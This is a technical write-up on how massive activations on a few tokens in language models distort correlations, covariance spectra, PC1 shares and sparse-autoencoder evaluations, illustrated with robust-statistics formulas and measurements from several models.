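The result is simplest when both neurons have shifts of the same size and sign relative to their background standard deviations. Let $\rho$ be the correlation on ordinary tokens, and let $s = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a^2/\sigma^2$ be the variance that the shift adds, as a multiple of the background variance. Then

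$$r = \frac{\rho + s}{1+s}.$$

This is a weighted average of $\rho$ and 1, in which the extreme tokens have weight $s/(1+s)$. If the shifts have opposite signs, they pull the correlation towards −1 instead. The extreme tokens get half the weight when $s = 1$, which requires a shift of about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, or about 32 if one token in a thousand is extreme.

In this model, the extreme values of both neurons fall on the same tokens and have a fixed size. Massive activations in the residual stream come close to this, since the affected dimensions spike together in almost fixed ratios. Equal variance in both groups is a less accurate assumption, because massive activations vary more across sequences than ordinary ones. But in Llama 2 7B, the variance of the largest massive activation is only 0.3% of its squared average, so this variation hardly changes the result.

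### Three examples

Suppose one token in a thousand is extreme ($\varepsilon = 0.001$), both neurons have a background variance of 1, and every nonzero shift has a size of 100. A shift then adds $0.001 \times 0.999 \times 100^2 = 9.99$ to a neuron's variance.

| Correlation on ordinary tokens | Shift of A | Shift of B | Pooled covariance | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 9.99 | 0.91 |
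| 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 100 | −100 | −9.19 | −0.84 |

Two unrelated neurons appear to be closely linked, even when the shifts are unequal. With shifts of 100 and 50, the correlation is still 0.81, and it approaches 1 as both shifts grow, whatever their ratio.

When only neuron A has a shift, the covariance stays at 0.8 because B's activations are ordinary on the extreme tokens. But A's standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.3, which shrinks the correlation by a factor of 3.3. The same happens to A's correlation with every other neuron that has no shift, so A seems nearly unrelated to neurons it tracks closely on ordinary tokens.

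When a few tokens shift two neurons strongly in opposite directions, they turn a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one. This is more likely in gated feed-forward blocks, whose neurons can take large positive or large negative values. A GELU neuron can't fall far below zero, so its large shifts are almost always positive.

All of these pooled values are calculated correctly. The unrelated neurons do take large values on the same tokens, which a researcher studying attention sinks might want to know. But someone who reads "0.91" would expect one neuron to predict the other on ordinary text, and it does not do so on 99.9% of the tokens.

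Extreme tokens can distort the correlation even when they follow the same trend as the ordinary ones. Wilcox (2023), in *Robust Correlation Coefficients That Deal With Bad Leverage Points*, distinguishes "bad" leverage points, which are far out and off the line through most of the data, from "good" ones, which are far out but close to the line. He wants to keep the good ones because they help to determine the slope. Suppose that A and B have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary tokens and that their shifts are 100 and 80. The extreme tokens then lie exactly on the regression line for predicting B from A, so its slope stays at 0.8, but the correlation rises to 0.98. The case for keeping such points is weak for massive activations, because a nearly constant value on the first token is little evidence of how the neurons behave on the rest of the text.

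Real shifts can be much larger than 100. The two largest massive activations in Llama 2 7B average 2,557 and −1,507, and Sun, Chen and colleagues measured averages of −1,278 and −788 in Llama 2 13B. Suppose that each sequence of 4,096 tokens has one extreme token, and that the two affected dimensions are unrelated across the other tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. (At less extreme positions, the measured standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.8.) The predicted correlation is then −0.999 in Llama 2 7B and 0.995 in Llama 2 13B. Even with a standard deviation of 10 across the other tokens, the correlation in Llama 2 7B would be −0.89. The correlation is positive when the two extreme values have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

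Feed-forward neurons have the same problem as these residual-stream dimensions. The analysis of gated blocks by Sun, Canziani and colleagues implies that the neurons that write the spike also take extreme values on the same tokens. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports similar spikes in ungated blocks and traces them to the up-projection, the matrix whose outputs become the neurons. The shifts should be smaller in most other layers, because RMSNorm (before its learned scale) limits the magnitude of every coordinate of a block's input to $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. However, the normalised vectors of spike tokens are nearly identical, so each neuron in these layers takes nearly the same value on all of them, which produces the fixed shift of the two-group model.

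### Large on every token or extreme on a few?

An outlier dimension with large values on all tokens affects the covariance matrix but need not affect any correlation. Multiplying all of a dimension's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves its correlations unchanged. Croux and Dehon use this invariance in *Robustness versus efficiency for nonparametric correlation measures* to set all means to zero and all variances to one without loss of generality.

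Rare extremes are different because no single multiplication or offset turns the ordinary column into the one with spikes. The table compares three versions of a normally distributed neuron, each paired with a neuron that has a variance of 1 and no extreme values. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, measures how much a column's variance depends on rare values.

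| Version of the neuron | Variance | Covariance with partner | Correlation with partner | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Every value multiplied by 3.3, then raised by 50 | 11 | 2.65 | 0.80 | 3 |
| One value in 1,000 raised by 100 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 825 |

The two altered versions have the same variance, so a list of the dimensions with the largest variances would not distinguish them, but kurtosis does. Computing correlations instead of covariances fully corrects the rescaled version but introduces the error in the version with spikes. Correcting that error requires leaving out the extreme tokens or limiting their influence.

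The invariance holds only if the scale is the same on every token. Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, study stock prices, whose variability changes during the day. They show that the Pearson correlation then converges to $\lambda\rho$ instead of $\rho$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\overline{\sigma_x\sigma_y}}{\sqrt{\overline{\sigma_x^2}\;\overline{\sigma_y^2}}}$$

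and the bars are averages over time. The same formula applies to tokens if both neurons keep constant means and a constant correlation while their standard deviations vary. Suppose that neuron $x$ has a standard deviation of 1 on half of the tokens and 3 on the other half, while $y$ always has 1. Then $\lambda = 2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, and a correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.72. An outlier dimension whose spread depends on the kind of token could cause such an error. It is much milder than the effect of a joint shift, because $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Varying scale can weaken a correlation, but it can't create one or reverse its sign.

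The effect also depends on how the extreme values are spread over the tokens. In *Cellwise Outliers*, Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) contrast two standard models. In casewise contamination, a whole row of the data matrix comes from a different distribution. In the simplest cellwise model, single entries are contaminated independently of one another. If neurons A and B in the examples had their extreme values on independently chosen tokens, those values would not create a false correlation. They would still increase both variances, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.07.

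Massive activations affect only a few entries in a row, but they occur in the same rows across all affected columns, which makes them easier to remove. If 0.1% of the entries in a matrix with 768 columns were extreme independently of one another, about 54% of the rows would contain at least one, which is too many to discard. If the extreme entries all fall in the same 0.1% of rows, discarding those tokens removes all of them. Discarding tokens is not an option for an outlier dimension that is large on at least half of them.

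### How much can one token do?

Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate outliers, has two standard measures of this weakness. The influence function gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a chosen point, divided by the amount. For the Pearson correlation of normally distributed data, Croux and Dehon quote a result from 1975:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x,y) = xy - \rho\,\frac{x^2+y^2}{2}.$$

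Here $x$ and $y$ are the token's distances from the two means, in standard deviations. The term $xy$ is the token's contribution to the covariance, and the other term corrects for the larger variances. Expanding the two-group formula for small $\varepsilon$ gives the same expression with the shifts in place of $x$ and $y$.

For $\rho = 0.8$, a token at (10, 10) has an influence of 20, a token at (10, 0) has −40, and a token at (10, −10) has −180. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, one such token therefore changes the correlation by about 0.0002, −0.0004 or −0.0018, which is harmless. But doubling the distances quadruples the influence, and statisticians call the influence function unbounded because it has no upper limit.

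The approximation holds only while the total effect is small. For two unrelated neurons with shifts of 100 on one token in a thousand, it gives a correlation of 10, but the exact value is 0.91. Even moderate outliers can distort the correlation if there are enough of them. Croux and Dehon simulated samples of 200 uncorrelated pairs and moved some points to a distance of only about 2.1 standard deviations along the diagonal. With 5% of the points moved, the Pearson correlation already had by far the largest mean squared error of the measures they compared.

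The breakdown value is the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to make an estimate useless. Wilcox puts it at $1/n$ for the Pearson correlation, so one observation is enough at any sample size. Since a correlation always lies between −1 and 1, "useless" needs a definition. In *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019) use the smallest share of contaminated data that can push the correlation of two identical variables down to zero or below. The Pearson correlation's breakdown value is then zero, because any fraction suffices if the values are extreme enough.

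Raymaekers and Rousseeuw mention that a single far outlier can change a correlation from 0.9 to zero or to −0.9. In the two-group model, one token among 1,000 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to zero if its activations on the two neurons shift in opposite directions by about 30 standard deviations, and to −0.9 if they shift by about 134. One token among a million needs opposite shifts of about 1,000 standard deviations to reduce a perfect correlation to zero. Shifts of this size occur in language models. With the shifts of Llama 2 7B and a background standard deviation of 1, a single first token among a million would turn a perfect correlation into −0.57.

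An estimator can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Robust Distance Covariance* (2024) reports that the normal scores correlation, which replaces each value with the normal quantile for its rank, has an unbounded influence function but a breakdown value of 12.4%. The same paper finds that some versions of distance covariance, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, have a bounded influence function but a breakdown value of zero. The Pearson correlation has an unbounded influence function and a breakdown value of zero.

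### Why do short inputs make it worse?

If each sequence of $T$ tokens has one extreme token, then the contamination fraction is $\varepsilon = 1/T$, so the researcher sets it by choosing the sequence length. A million tokens contain about 7,800 first tokens when split into sequences of 128, but 244 when split into sequences of 4,096. The table repeats the three examples for different lengths, again with a background variance of 1 and shifts of 100.

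| Tokens per sequence | Unrelated neurons, equal shifts | True correlation 0.8, only one shift | True correlation 0.8, opposite shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.98 |
| 512 | 0.95 | 0.18 | −0.91 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.43 | −0.48 |
| 32,768 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Two research groups could therefore study the same pair of neurons in the same model, use the same number of tokens from the same text, and report correlations of 0.95 and 0.71. Using longer sequences reduces the false correlation between the unrelated neurons only slowly. Each sequence would need about 190,000 tokens to bring it below 0.05.

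In short inputs, even moderate shifts on one token can substantially change a correlation. If two unrelated neurons both rise by 10 standard deviations on the first token, their correlation is 0.02 in sequences of 4,096 tokens, which few researchers would notice, but 0.44 in sequences of 128 tokens. This effect is worth checking for in layers where normalisation keeps the shifts modest, and in datasets of single questions or sentences.

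MPT and GPT-2, like Llama 2 13B, have massive activations only on the first token, but some models have more than one extreme token per sequence. Llama 2 7B can have two, so $\varepsilon$ can reach $2/T$. In Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, delimiters and some common words can be extreme as well. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, Sun, Chen and colleagues found most of these extra tokens near the beginning, so longer sequences should still lower $\varepsilon$, though less predictably.

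### Why doesn't more data help?

Adding more sequences of the same length doesn't change the proportion of extreme to ordinary tokens. Croux and Dehon explain that the sample correlation converges to the correlation of the distribution that generated the data. Here that distribution is a mixture of extreme and ordinary tokens, so the unrelated neurons in sequences of 1,000 tokens have a correlation of about 0.91 whether the sample contains a million tokens or a hundred million.

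A large sample can make the result look more trustworthy. For uncorrelated, normally distributed data, the standard error of the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million tokens. The bias of 0.91 is about 900 times as large, and no confidence interval calculated from the pooled data will reveal it. Comparing two halves of the sequences won't reveal it either, because both halves have the same contamination fraction.

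Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, point out that if an adversary can replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data at will, no estimator's error goes to zero as the sample grows. But the unavoidable error can be small, for example of order $\varepsilon$ for the mean of normally distributed data with unit variance. The hard cases in their survey are outliers that look unremarkable individually but together distort the estimate, whereas simple pruning often finds the most extreme points. Massive activations are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and usually fall on predictable tokens, so most of the bias in these examples is avoidable.

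## How do these values come to dominate the covariance spectrum?

A correlation uses only two columns of the activation matrix, while a covariance spectrum depends on all of them. A few extreme tokens can therefore dominate the whole spectrum even if their extreme values lie in only two or three dimensions. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

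### One new direction

In the two-group model, the extreme tokens add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a_i a_j$ to the covariance of dimensions $i$ and $j$. Let $\delta = (a_1, \ldots, a_d)$ be the vector of all shifts and $\Sigma_0$ the covariance matrix of the ordinary tokens. The pooled covariance matrix is then

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^{\top}.$$

Every column of $\delta\delta^{\top}$ is a multiple of $\delta$, so this matrix has rank one. Along a direction $v$ of length one, the pooled variance is

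$$v^{\top}\Sigma v = v^{\top}\Sigma_0 v + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(v\cdot\delta)^2,$$

and the second term vanishes for every $v$ perpendicular to $\delta$. The extreme tokens add variance along one line and leave the variance in all perpendicular directions as it was.

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 on ordinary tokens, and one token in 128 is shifted by a vector $\delta$ of length 1,000. The shift adds $\frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128}\cdot 1{,}000^2 \approx 7{,}751$ to the variance along $\delta$. The total variance rises from 4,096 to about 11,847, and PC1 accounts for about 7,752 of it.

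| Measure | Ordinary tokens only | With one extreme token in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 0.02% | 65% |
| Participation ratio | 4,096 | 2.3 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 4,096 | 34 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 4,096 | about 3,800 |

The other 127 tokens still vary equally in all 4,096 directions, so a participation ratio of 2.3 greatly understates how many directions the model uses for text. In sequences of 4,096 tokens, the same shift gives PC1 only 5.6% of the variance but still limits the participation ratio to at most about 290.

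In this example, PC1 accounts for half of the variance when the shift has a length of about 727. The spectrum is the same whether the shift is 727 in one dimension or about 11 in every dimension. The two largest massive activations in Llama 2 7B together produce a shift of length about 2,970. With unit variances elsewhere and one such token per sequence, PC1 would account for 94% of the variance in sequences of 128 tokens and 34% in sequences of 4,096.

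On real text, the ordinary tokens have their own large and small principal components. By a standard result on rank-one changes, adding the extreme tokens leaves the second eigenvalue no larger than the old first one, the third no larger than the old second one, and so on. Only one eigenvalue can therefore rise above the old range, and the rest of the spectrum stays close to that of the ordinary tokens. This also holds if the extreme tokens differ in size but lie along the same line, as they roughly do when a model produces its spikes in fixed proportions. Extreme tokens in a different direction would add a second large eigenvalue.

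The participation ratio loses almost all information about the rest of the spectrum once PC1 is large. If $w_1$ is the PC1 share and $\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}}$ the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues, then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} = w_1^2 + \frac{(1-w_1)^2}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}}},$$

so the participation ratio can never exceed $1/w_1^2$. At a PC1 share of 97%, it is 1.06 whether the remaining variance occupies ten effective directions or a thousand.

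An outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 88 across all tokens would produce the same eigenvalues as the example above if the other dimensions kept a variance of 1. Kurtosis again distinguishes the two cases. Along PC1, it is 3 for a normally distributed outlier dimension and about 126 for one extreme token in 128.

### Measured PC1 shares

Delisle and Tan recorded the residual stream after the middle layer on Wikipedia paragraphs truncated to 128 tokens. They pooled all tokens, including the first, and subtracted the mean. In seven of their ten models, the first principal component explained between 93% and 99.9% of the variance. The lowest shares were 70% in Gemma-2-9B and 78% in Gemma-2-2B.

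Very few tokens produced these shares. On held-out text, tokens with very large norms made up 1.4% of the sample in GPT-2, 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two-group model gives the length of shift that this implies, since

$$\frac{w_1}{1-w_1} \approx \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0$ is the total variance of the ordinary tokens. The shift has to be about 47 times the typical distance of an ordinary token from the mean in GPT-2, 30 times in Pythia-1.4B and 220 times in Qwen-2.5-7B. These are plausible sizes for massive activations.

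The same formula predicts how the PC1 share falls as the context gets longer. Delisle and Tan measured the share in Pythia-160M at three context lengths, though for a different purpose. The last column below shows the predicted shares, calculated from the first measurement on the assumption that the number of extreme tokens per context stays the same.

| Tokens per context | Measured PC1 share | Predicted from the first row |
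|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | – |
| 512 | 66.6% | 64% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 31% |

The agreement is close for such a crude model. A PC1 share is hard to interpret without the context length, because changing the context length can move the share from almost all of the variance to a third of it in the same layer of the same model.

Depth affects the spectrum at least as much. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component (PC1) has 10% of the variance after the first layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. Its share stays above 87% up to the ninth layer and falls to 45% after the eleventh. In versions of the model with random weights, the share doesn't exceed about 5% at any layer, so the concentration is learned. The contrast between the middle and end of the network is sharper in the larger Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 has 93% of the variance after the thirteenth of 24 layers and 11%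 after the last. This drop fits the fact that a late layer cancels massive activations. But in Pythia-160M the share rises again to 64% after the last layer, and falls to 6% only after the final normalisation, which puts all tokens on a similar scale.

A direction can hold over 90% of the variance and still carry little information about the text that a linear regression can recover. Delisle and Tan found that, in eight models, a token's position along PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common tokens are in the training data, while the activations without PC1 explained at least 91%. The 1.4% figure probably understates the link, because least-squares regression, like the Pearson correlation, is sensitive to extreme values. In Pythia-1.4B, where the regression on PC1 explained 0.2%, the rank correlation between token frequency and the size of the PC1 coordinate was about 0.54.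 Ordinary tokens differ along PC1 in a way that relates to frequency, but these differences are tiny compared with the distance to the spikes.

### A bound for a single sequence

The two-group model assumes that all extreme tokens have the same mean shift. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result that needs no such assumption. Take the activation matrix $X$ of one sequence, with rows $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{T-1}$, where $x_0$ belongs to the first token. Let

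$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. So $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ is the combined squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The theorem states that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$ satisfies

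$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R.$$

The square of the largest singular value of $X$ is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$, so any unit vector gives a lower bound. If $v$ points along $x_0$, the first row contributes its squared length, $M$, and every other row contributes the square of its component along $x_0$. These squares sum to $\alpha R$, so the lower bound is $M + \alpha R$.

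All squared singular values together add up to $M+R$. With $c = M/R$, the leading direction's share $p_1$ is therefore at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

This also limits the entropy $H$ of the shares. If the leading direction has at least the share $p$, the entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of $X$:

$$H \leq -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1).$$

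In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a sequence of 128 tokens has $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $R \approx 127 \times 4{,}096 \approx 520{,}000$. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the leading direction accounts for at least 66% of the total. The entropy is at most 2.3, so the effective rank is at most 10 out of a possible 128.

The theorem concerns the matrix as recorded, without subtracting column means, so $\sigma_1^2$ measures squared size, not variance. Centring barely changes the contribution of a single extreme row, which it multiplies by $1-1/T$, but it removes any offset that all tokens share. If every ordinary token in the example had the value 64 in one dimension, and there were no extreme tokens, this dimension alone would give the uncentred matrix a leading share of 50%. Centring would reduce that to 0.02%. The term $\alpha R$ can contain such a shared offset, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues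 found that this term stayed small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, where the first token's length almost completely determined $\sigma_1$.

The ratio $c$ matters, not the absolute size of the spike. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others in a sequence of 1,024 tokens, then $c \approx 10$ and the leading share is at least 91%. Gemma 7B reaches a high ratio in an unusual way. Its first token starts with a very long vector, and the middle layers shrink the other tokens' vectors.

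In six models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed that the entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's norm jumped. They tested this connection in LLaMA3 8B by deleting only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token. This token's vector normally becomes at least a hundred times as long as the others, but after the deletion it stayed within a factor of two. The entropy, which falls to 0.02 in the intact model, remained between 0.4 and 0.5 through the middle layers, and the attention sinks disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up the spike in several steps, they had to delete the contributions at every step to remove the compression completely.

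The size of the recovery depends on the unit of entropy, which the paper labels as normalised in its plots but gives in bits in the text. After the deletion, a prompt of 100 tokens would have about ten effective directions if 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, but only 1.4, hardly more than in the intact model, if it is in bits. The plots' label is more likely to be right, since the researchers describe the result as the end of compression.

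### Does a compression valley describe the text?

Researchers call the dip in entropy in the middle of a network a "compression valley". Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues lean towards the natural reading that the model condenses the text there, keeping the main ideas and dropping details. They point out that classifiers trained on a model's activations do best at 25–75% of its depth, where the valley lies, and suggest that compression helps.

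Their own theorem weakens the argument, because it implies that the entropy of the whole matrix collapses when the first token's vector grows, even if every other vector stays unchanged. A valley in entropy measured over all tokens is therefore no evidence that the content tokens' vectors have become simpler. Good classification must come from tokens that differ between texts, and the entropy hardly depends on those.

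The deletion experiment supports the view that the valley comes from one token, but it also changes everything that later layers compute. A cleaner test leaves the model unchanged and drops the token from the recorded activations. When Delisle and Tan did this, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the Llama model, at least, the concentration in the middle layer comes almost entirely from one token.

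The same question arises for the effective ranks that Eliasof computed for 14 models on multiple-choice prompts. These ranks also reach their minimum at an intermediate layer, and Eliasof interprets this as a stage where the model compresses the whole prompt before comparing the answers. The calculation subtracts the mean over tokens, but a single extreme row remains almost as extreme after the subtraction.

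Several results are what one would expect from spikes. The minimum in effective rank was missing in untrained Pythia models. It stayed at nearly the same depth when Eliasof reordered the answers, and the compression persisted when placeholders of similar length replaced the answers. In all six combinations of model and dataset tested, the feed-forward block at the minimum lowered the effective rank while attention raised it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the network, which corresponds to the fourth of its 28 layers. That layer's feed-forward block is also one of the two that write most strongly along the PC1 that Delisle and Tan found in the middle of the same model. The match is only approximate because the depths Eliasof compared were a few layers apart.

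Content tokens may also become simpler, but there is evidence that they keep a good deal of detail. Eliasof copied the vectors of a different answer into the model at the compressed stage, leaving all other tokens unchanged, and the model switched to that answer in about one case in ten. The vectors of an individual answer evidently still carried enough information to affect the choice.

### Error that the total score hides

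A dominant PC1 also affects how researchers judge sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions, or features. Their standard score, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), gives the error along PC1 the weight $w_1$ and the error outside it only $1-w_1$. Training minimises the squared error, so it rewards accuracy along PC1 far more than accuracy elsewhere. In GPT-2, missing 1% of the variance along PC1 costs as much as missing 31% of all the variance outside it. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained accordingly reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, and the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Setting the error along PC1 to zero gives

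$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{outside}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

The true error outside PC1 is ten times the reported error when PC1's share is 90%, and a hundred times when it is 99%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models where it was measured on held-out text.

| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
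| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

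The Qwen autoencoders have the best total score in the table and the worst result outside PC1. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total error but does better outside PC1 than four of the other models. Differences in total score between these models mostly reflect the size of their spikes.

### Why the most important features fail to recur

Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point should find the same features if the features are real properties of the model. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature in the other run. They also ranked the features by importance, measured as the rise in the model's prediction error when they set that feature to zero in the reconstruction.

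In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the most important features were less stable than features overall. Only 4–13% of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 47–63% of all features. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

The explanation lies in the geometry of a single dominant direction. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An autoencoder could represent a spike $a v$ with one feature along $v$, but it can do equally well with two features that each point partly elsewhere:

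$$d_{+} = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_{-} = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_{+} + d_{-}).$$

The components along $u$ cancel. This works for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90°, so in thousands of dimensions there are infinitely many perfect solutions, and each run ends up with a different one. The autoencoders in these experiments allowed at most 64 active features per token but did not limit how strongly those features could activate, so nothing favored the simplest solution.

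Removing one of the two features breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of length $\frac{a}{2}\tan\theta$ along $u$. At an angle of 60°, the error is 0.87 times the length of the spike, in a direction where ordinary activations are small. The model's predictions get much worse, and the feature moves to the top of the ranking. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this alone caused 88–100% of the damage.

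Each model had between 38 and 106 such features, about 1% of those in use. In three models, these features took up about 63 of the 64 available places on the extreme tokens. So a few tokens can determine which features a researcher selects for closer study, even though those features have little to do with the text.

The two Llama models fit the pattern less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40% of the top 50 features recurred, although its PC1 share was as high as GPT-2's. Its spike occurs at the BOS token, and the features that reconstruct it are active almost nowhere else, so they affect fewer of the predictions used in the ranking. Across all models, the recurrence of the top features had a Pearson correlation of −0.93 with the PC1 share but a Spearman correlation of only −0.73. The two Gemma models probably account for much of the difference, because they are far from the rest on both measures.

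### Where the concentration is moderate

Some published spectra show no dominant component in the middle layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many principal components it takes to reach 90% of the variance:

| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
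| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The results for the first three models agree with Delisle and Tan's measurements, but those for Llama-3.1-8B seem to contradict them. In the middle of that model, Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance on one component, whereas Li and Subramani needed 2,051 components to account for 90%.

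The choice of tokens explains most of this. Li and Subramani fed the models whole sentences but recorded activations only at selected words. Llama's tokenizer puts a BOS token in front of the sentence, so no word is in first position and the spike never enters the sample. The largest values they recorded in the middle layers were about 30–40 in the Llama model, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen tokenizers don't add a BOS token by default, so the first word of a sentence takes the first position and probably brings the spike into the sample. The figures alone don't show whether OLMo-2-7B has no large spikes or just has none on the selected words.

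Li and Subramani describe the first group as models that compress their representations sharply in the middle layers. Their other results suggest that this compression loses little information. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, where one component accounts for at least 90% of the variance, a small classifier still identified a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, with 97% accuracy.

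Depth has the opposite effect in models whose words carry no spike. In Llama-3.1-8B, explaining half of the variance takes 240 components in the middle layer but only 35 in the final one. This is consistent with Macocco and colleagues' finding that outlier dimensions are usually most common in the last layer. A low PC1 share in one layer therefore does not guarantee a low share in the next, and the cause of a high share can differ between layers.

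Centring matters a great deal for outlier dimensions with a large constant value, but a rare spike dominates the spectrum with or without it, so centring explains only part of the disagreement between studies. Oskin's models, which are the size of GPT-2 small, had a participation ratio of about ten in the middle of the network. The ratio cannot exceed $1/w_1^2$, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, so PC1 had at most about 32% of the variance there, compared with 97% in GPT-2 itself. The spikes in Oskin's sample must have been much weaker or rarer, but it is unclear whether this was because of the training, the length of the sequences or the tokens included.

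## Does it help to leave out particular tokens?

Since a few extreme tokens distort the estimates, the simplest remedy is to drop them from the recorded activations before calculating anything. The model still processes the whole text, so its computation does not change. This removes the distortion almost completely in some models but has almost no effect in others, because the rule for choosing tokens misses some of the extreme ones.

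### Rules based on position, type and size

Some researchers drop the first position of every sequence. This needs no measurement and suits models, such as GPT-2, whose massive activations occur only there.

Others drop special tokens, meaning the BOS, end-of-sequence (EOS) and padding tokens that the tokenizer adds to the text. According to Delisle and Tan, the public autoencoder collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope do this. Researchers sometimes drop delimiters too, as Gurnee and colleagues did with newlines.

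A norm filter drops every token whose vector is unusually long, for example more than ten times the median length. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) filtered out activations with extremely large norms when training autoencoders for seven Qwen models, but did not state the cutoff. Most of these outliers came from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially from the first token.

Whichever rule researchers choose, it has to find nearly all the extreme tokens. In the two-group model, the ratio of PC1's variance to the remaining variance is roughly proportional to the number of extreme tokens. If a fraction $q$ of them stays in the sample, a PC1 share of $w_1$ becomes

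$$w_1' \approx \frac{q\,w_1}{q\,w_1 + 1 - w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.7% of the variance. Removing nine out of ten extreme tokens would still leave it with 74%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing 99 out of 100 would leave it with 88%.

### What happens to PC1?

Delisle and Tan recomputed the principal components of the middle layer after excluding different tokens. They used 128 Wikipedia paragraphs, truncated to 128 tokens each.

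| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
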